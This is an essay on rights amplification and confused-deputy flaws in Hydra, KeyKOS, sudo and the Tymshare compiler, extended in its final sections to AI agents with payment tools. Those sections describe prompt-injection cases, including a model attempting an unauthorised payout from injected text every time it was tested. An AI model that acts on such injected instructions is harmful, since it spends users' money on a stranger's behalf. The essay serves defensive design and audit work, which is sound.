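| It cannot undo some restrictions | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| Little code uses it | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | No | Unknown |
| A record names the requester | Unknown | Partly | Unknown | No | Yes | Partly | Partly |

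The column for agent payment tools describes the frameworks' defaults, which do not check each call. "Unknown" means that the answer cannot be determined from public accounts.

### Finding the amplifier and everyone who holds it

A single search of a Unix disk can find every set-user-ID program. Tymshare's administrators could presumably also have listed the programs with a home files license, but that list would not have shown which file-opening requests depended on the license. In the mint's code, a reader can see who holds the unsealer and the one line that uses it.

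Capabilities make the list of holders harder to keep, because a holder can copy them and pass them on. Cohen and Jefferson describe a user who shares a file by leaving a capability for it in an object that a colleague can also reach. The colleague can copy the capability into a second shared object, where a third person can pick it up. She can also put a capability for the first shared object in the second, which lets the third person collect whatever the owner later leaves in the first. The list of holders grows although the owner has done nothing new. The owner can prevent this by withholding ENVRTS, the right to store a capability outside the running procedure, from both the file's capability and the colleague's capability for the shared object.

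A complete list is little use if a program can get the same effect another way. The mint has no other way to create money, provided the language keeps its variables private. Meta checked password resets, but the check did not work on one code path. A Hydra procedure normally started with its own capabilities and its arguments, but it could also get capabilities another way. Whoever created a process could attach a "process base", an object whose capabilities were open to every procedure that ran in the process. An auditor who looked only at the arguments would miss those capabilities.

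Hardy warns that some systems added capabilities to older mechanisms and got more of the disadvantages of both than the advantages. Capsicum, an addition to Unix, addresses this by letting a program enter a mode where it can no longer turn file names into capabilities. Until the program enters that mode, it can still get access in all the older ways.

The same condition applies to checks on AI agents. Mellafe Zuvic says a gate protects equally well inside the application, beside it, or at a central gateway, as long as every call with side effects goes through it. Dantuluri and Sundi say a gate on a single call is not designed to handle a stolen token, a hijacked sub-agent, or authority that grows as one agent hands work to another.

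### What the caller has to bring

A Hydra caller passes a capability for the object, whereas Unix's `passwd` opens the password file by name, and a name can resolve to the wrong file. In *String processing errors* (2026), a mailing-list thread, Jonathan Shapiro points out that if a program sees some chosen directory as the whole file system, and that environment is badly built, `passwd` could be tricked into using an entirely fabricated password file. He says that almost any problem that comes from exploiting ambient authority can also come from changing what a name refers to, so he does not treat this as a simple argument for capabilities. A program that receives an open file or a capability does not have to look up the name again, although whoever looked it up first could still have made a mistake.

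Amplification should require specific rights to the object a caller passes, because otherwise any caller with weak access to it can unlock strong access. Hydra's Datafile-Append requires the append right, so a colleague who may only read the file can't use it to write. A KeyKOS domain creator opens a program for any start key, including one that its owner meant for viewing figures. Hydra is easier to audit because the requirement is in one field of the template. Sudo also requires a matching rule and usually a password from most callers, but an auditor has to read sudo's code to find out whether it enforces these requirements.

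### What the extra authority can do

In the mint, a deposit uses the unsealed function for one subtraction and then discards it. A KeyKOS service key gives access to an entire program and lasts until somebody destroys the program or the key. An auditor can stop tracing a short-lived gain in authority when the call ends, but must follow a lasting gain wherever the holder might send it. Account recovery has to provide a lasting gain because the owner needs a password that keeps working, so the evidence at the start is more important.

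Hydra lets callers impose restrictions that a template cannot remove. Cohen and Jefferson designed rights so that adding one to a capability never reduces what its holder can do. If E(R) is the set of effects that a set of rights R makes possible, then

R ⊆ R′ implies E(R) ⊆ E(R′).

If rights are monotonic, removing one can never open a new route to harm. If amplification also cannot restore that right, an auditor can rule out every effect that depends on it without reading the procedure's code. In Hydra, amplification cannot restore MDFYRTS, the right to modify an object.

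In the invoice example, the user's read-only limit existed only as a phrase in a message, so the orchestrator could lose it. Meta's system did better on this point than on most others because, according to Meta, a password reset left two-factor authentication in place.

### How much code, and whose request

An auditor can check every use of the mint's unsealer by reading sixteen lines. At Tymshare, the license applied to every file the compiler opened, so an auditor had to read the whole compiler. A small program can still be wrong, as the Joe-E purse was in its handling of negative amounts, but a reader has a reasonable chance of checking every case.

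The capability systems do worst at keeping records. Sudo, which lacks most of the other properties, writes each use to the system log. The mint keeps no record, so if Alice's balance falls, the code gives her no way to find out which deposit reduced it.

Hydra offers a partial substitute by letting a user prevent a recipient from sharing a capability. If she gives one colleague a capability without ENVRTS and strange changes then appear in the object, she knows that the colleague is responsible, because the colleague could not have passed the capability to another user. Cohen and Jefferson consider this accountability more important than the extra protection against error. Once she has given the capability to two people, she can no longer tell which of them made the changes.

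With AI agents, a log can record a valid credential and a known program without showing which person's task led to the action. Surapani and colleagues call this the "attribution gap". They cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their environments. Having each agent sign its part of the chain would help, but a signature shows only that the holder of a key approved a task, not that a person intended the particular payment that resulted. The agent must also be unable to alter the log, or an attacker who takes over the agent could erase the evidence.

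### Two older standards

Designers had general tests for security code before most of these systems existed. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported the work of a panel that advised the US Air Force on letting people with different security clearances share a computer. The panel recommended a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, another program or a device against a list of what is authorised. The mechanism that does the checking has to meet three requirements:

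- nobody can tamper with it;
- it always runs;
- it is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson applies these requirements to GCOS III, a Honeywell operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but the program had to call the supervisor for input and output. The supervisor mostly ran with that confinement switched off, so the check did not always run. Treating the supervisor itself as the checking mechanism would not meet the requirements either, because with its supporting software it came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many to analyse completely. Several teams had also broken into it.

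Later cases failed these requirements. Meta's check worked but did not always run. Sudo's 2025 directory flaw allowed tampering, because a caller could load code into the program that was checking whether the caller was authorized. If some programs must bypass the check, Anderson treats them as part of the security apparatus and requires them to be tamper-proof and small. Every amplifier creates such an exception. A set-user-ID program owned by root is exempt from nearly every file check on the machine, whereas a Hydra procedure is exempt only for one argument of one type.

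But Tymshare's system could have met all three requirements and still lost its billing file. The operating system checked the request to open `(SYSX)BILL` and approved it. Anderson allows authorisation to depend on the user "and/or program function". The compiler had authority on both grounds, and either was enough. The requirements ensure that a check happens, but they provide no way to tell which of two authorities a program is using or who chose the target.

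*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) gives eight design principles, most of which match something in the table. "Economy of mechanism" means keeping designs small and simple, because an unwanted path to a file causes no trouble in ordinary use and people find it only by inspecting the code line by line. Both of sudo's decade-old flaws were of this kind. "Least privilege" means giving each program only the authority it needs, which limits damage and leaves fewer programs to audit after a privilege is misused.

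Under the principle of separation of privilege, a lock should need two keys, so that a single accident or breach of trust cannot open it. Saltzer and Schroeder note that systems where users can define protected types of object usually depend on this principle. For example, amplification in Hydra needs both a template and the caller's capability, and in KeyKOS it needs both a brand and a start key.

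Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of "complete mediation" requires a check on every access and a reliable way to identify the source of every request. In the Tymshare compiler case, "source" is ambiguous because the compiler asked to open the file but the user supplied its name. Saltzer and Schroeder also advise being suspicious of any design that saves time by remembering an earlier check. Hydra's file system did this by checking rights only when a file was opened.

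"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" discusses records separately, under "compromise recording", and expresses doubts about them. An unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet can reveal a theft because the thief has to damage the cabinet, but a clever intruder in a computer system can repair the damage and alter the log.

Three of the table's properties, the main additions from the cases, have no close counterpart among the eight principles: a list of the amplifier's holders, a requirement that the caller pass the object itself, and restrictions that amplification cannot undo. Saltzer and Schroeder put Unix and Hydra in one class, as systems that let users write their own protected subsystems. That accurately describes what users can build, but the three properties explain why an auditor would find the resulting subsystems so different.

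The principles also include "fail-safe defaults", which the table leaves out. This means granting access only for a stated reason, so that a mistake tends to block a legitimate request and somebody complains. ScopeGate's early version did the opposite when it let through an amount that was not a number.

### Who can alter the billing file?

Saltzer and Schroeder explain how to find out whether a user called O'Hara could ever access a file. The auditor checks whether O'Hara has access now, can change the file's access rules, can change who may change those rules, and so on. At Tymshare, every answer could have been no and O'Hara could still have destroyed the billing records by giving their file name to the compiler, so the auditor has to read programs as well as access rules.

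Hardy mentions a second route, which he calls the tool of Trojan horses. A program gets all the authority of the user who runs it, so any program that a billing clerk runs could alter the billing file, even if the clerk ran it for another purpose.

Suppose, for example, that three clerks may write to the billing file, and between them they use forty programs. Ten other programs in the system directory have the home files license. In the Hydra version, the three clerks have capabilities with the right to modify a Datafile. They use the same forty programs but pass the Datafile to only two. Three of the Datafile subsystem's procedures have amplification templates.

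| Programs the auditor must read | Billing file | Datafile |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that receive the clerks' access | 40 | 2 |
| Programs with extra authority | 10 | 3 |
| Total | 50 | 5 |

In each of the fifty programs, the auditor has to find every place that writes a file and work out who chose its name. Then there is Tymshare's rule for opening files. Its fourteen "and"s and "or"s join fifteen conditions. If each condition can be true or false independently, there are

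2¹⁵ = 32,768

combinations. Many will lead to the same answer, but the auditor has to work out which.

For the Datafile, the auditor can rule out some code without reading it. A procedure whose template does not grant MDFYRTS cannot alter the file through the capability it receives. A caller whose own capability lacks that right cannot alter the file either, whichever procedure they call.

Besides the five programs, a Hydra auditor has to examine the code that set up the subsystem, whatever guards the capability for the type, any capabilities for this Datafile that the subsystem kept for itself, and the contents of the process base. If either of the two programs passes the file to another program, the auditor has to examine that program too. Finding the clerks may be harder than at Tymshare, because Hydra keeps no list of authorised people with the file, so the auditor has to trace copies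 of the file's capability through other objects. Both totals exclude the underlying operating system.

Still, the Hydra audit grows more slowly. An auditor must read each newly licensed program in Tymshare's system directory, even if it has nothing to do with billing. A new Hydra program doesn't need to be read until somebody gives it access to the Datafile or a template for the type.

### Four objections

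**A type manager can itself be a confused deputy.** Hydra's kernel checks types and rights, but it cannot check whether a procedure uses its extra rights for the intended purpose. In Karp's thread of July 2026, Douglas Crockford gave the extreme example of a deputy that gives its private key to anybody who asks. Karp replied that this is not a confused deputy, because nobody has designated a resource for it to act on. Crockford argued that no capability system can prevent such behaviour, but that capabilities make it easier to reason about.

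A confused deputy can arise even under a strict capability discipline if the deputy lets its client choose from a table of the deputy's own capabilities. Some claims for capabilities therefore seem too strong, such as Surapani and colleagues' statement that the confused deputy "cannot arise" under such a discipline. The auditor still has to read the code unless the deputy uses only capabilities to designate its targets, an exception that Mark Miller traces to Miller and colleagues. Miller's rule of thumb about rights amplification does suggest starting with the amplifiers.

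**Users have to trust the author.** Cohen and Jefferson accept this. Anderson goes further and says that everyone who builds or maintains a secure system on ordinary commercial software must be cleared and highly reliable, because a programmer could hide a "trap door" in the code.

The cases differ in who has to trust the code that amplifies authority. Hydra ran several file systems side by side, so a user who distrusted one could choose another. A flaw in sudo endangers everyone on the machine, including people who have never run it. Saltzer and Schroeder prefer an optional library to a mechanism that all users share, partly because a shared mechanism has to satisfy every user.

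A user can also limit the trust required by withholding MDFYRTS in Hydra or by checking a KeyKOS factory for holes. Cohen and Jefferson imagined a third approach, in which a trusted procedure would compile programs written in a language designed to make their behaviour easier to analyse, and store each one with a rating of how "repugnant" its behaviour could be. Users could consult the rating before running a program. No suitable language existed in 1975. Proof methods for capability programs have since made part of the idea practical, although somebody still has to decide what to prove.

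**Small trusted code tends to grow.** Sudo's two 2025 flaws came from features added in 2013 and 2023. Hydra's slow calls encouraged programmers to put more code behind each one. Trusted code can also shrink, as OpenSSH has shown by moving work out of its privileged process, but this took deliberate effort over two decades.

Some of the properties that make an amplification auditable still hold as the program grows. Cohen and Jefferson compare certifying a program in advance with checking it while it runs. In principle, certification happens only once and adds no overhead afterwards, but programs are often unfinished or wrong, and each change requires a new certification. A run-time restriction keeps working when the code changes. If Datafile-List grew to ten times its size, a caller who withheld MDFYRTS would have the same protection as before, but an auditor who had relied on reading the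 procedure would have to read it again.

**A confused deputy amplifies no reference, so it may be a different phenomenon from designed amplification.** When Datafile-Append runs, the kernel creates a capability with rights that the caller's capability lacked, whereas nobody's permissions changed when the Tymshare compiler overwrote the billing file. Rajani and colleagues showed that confused deputy attacks can succeed even where every write is permitted. The two mechanisms are therefore different, and "amplification" covers both only in a broad sense.

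An auditor of either accidental or designed amplification needs to know which requests can have which effects. When the amplification is designed, the auditor can look for whoever holds the template or unsealer. Accidental amplification involves no such object, so the auditor has to start with each program that has broad authority and ask whose input can steer it.

Both methods also need a separate statement of what the designers intended. Rajani and colleagues observe that if a program's authority is defined as every capability it obtains, a bug that leaks a capability breaks no rule. Likewise, unless someone has written down that users may not alter the billing file, the overwrite is something the system allows.

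### When a language model makes the decision

The properties make amplification auditable only if an auditor can learn what code will do by reading it. If a language model decides whether to use the extra authority, the program around the model may be short and clear, but reading it won't show the auditor what the model will decide.

Mellafe Zuvic's results for Latam-GPT, a Latin American language model, illustrate the problem. Tying an untrusted request to the user's task raised the rate at which the model attempted it from 0.32 to 0.52 in English, though that difference could be chance, and lowered it from 0.24 to 0.04 in Spanish. The tests used a compressed version of the model and an unusual way of calling tools, which may explain some of these results. But in a separate Spanish test about payments, the same model attempted the unauthorised payout ten times out of ten, so the 0.04 rate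 alone would have been badly misleading.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models differ permanently from older confused deputies. A database can keep commands separate from data, so programmers can prevent SQL injection completely. A language model only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, and has no built-in distinction between an instruction and a document. David C therefore calls it "inherently confusable" and advises against using one where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

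Surapani and colleagues similarly conclude that an instruction in a prompt cannot serve as an access control. Training a model to give its operator's instructions priority over a stranger's reduces the number of bad requests, and they think it is worth doing. But it works only some of the time, nobody can verify it against every possible input, and it leaves no record of a decision.

An auditor can still set a limit without predicting what the model will do. David C advises designers to assume that an attacker who controls the text has direct access to every tool the model can call. This is the topology bound again, under which the model might do anything its tools allow. A fixed check outside the model then reduces what the tools allow. ScopeGate refused all ten of Latam-GPT's payouts because the account was not on the approved list. It would also have refused them if somebody had tampered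 with the model's weights instead of its input.

Surapani and colleagues describe a tradeoff in where to put the check. A check near the model has access to the user's task, but a program may be able to bypass it by calling the tool another way. A check at the service that holds the money is hard to avoid, but it may receive only a valid credential. Surapani and colleagues recommend checks at several points. None of the mechanisms they reviewed could limit what a model infers by combining information from several tools, each of which it is allowed to read.

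David C also passes on a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model is processing information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An agent that opened a stranger's email would then lose its payment tool. This would stop the fraudulent invoice, but also the genuine one unless a person or a fixed rule approved it. An agent may also save text from a stranger's email and treat it as trusted in a later session, so an auditor would have to trace what the agent has stored as well as what it is reading now.

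Asking a person to approve each payment could recover the lost usefulness, but Surapani and colleagues warn that a box that contains only "Allow this action?" repeats the original problem, because the person cannot see whose purpose the payment serves. They want the request to show the operation, its arguments, the documents that influenced it and the limits the user set. They would keep such requests for decisions that matter, since people who see too many start approving them automatically.
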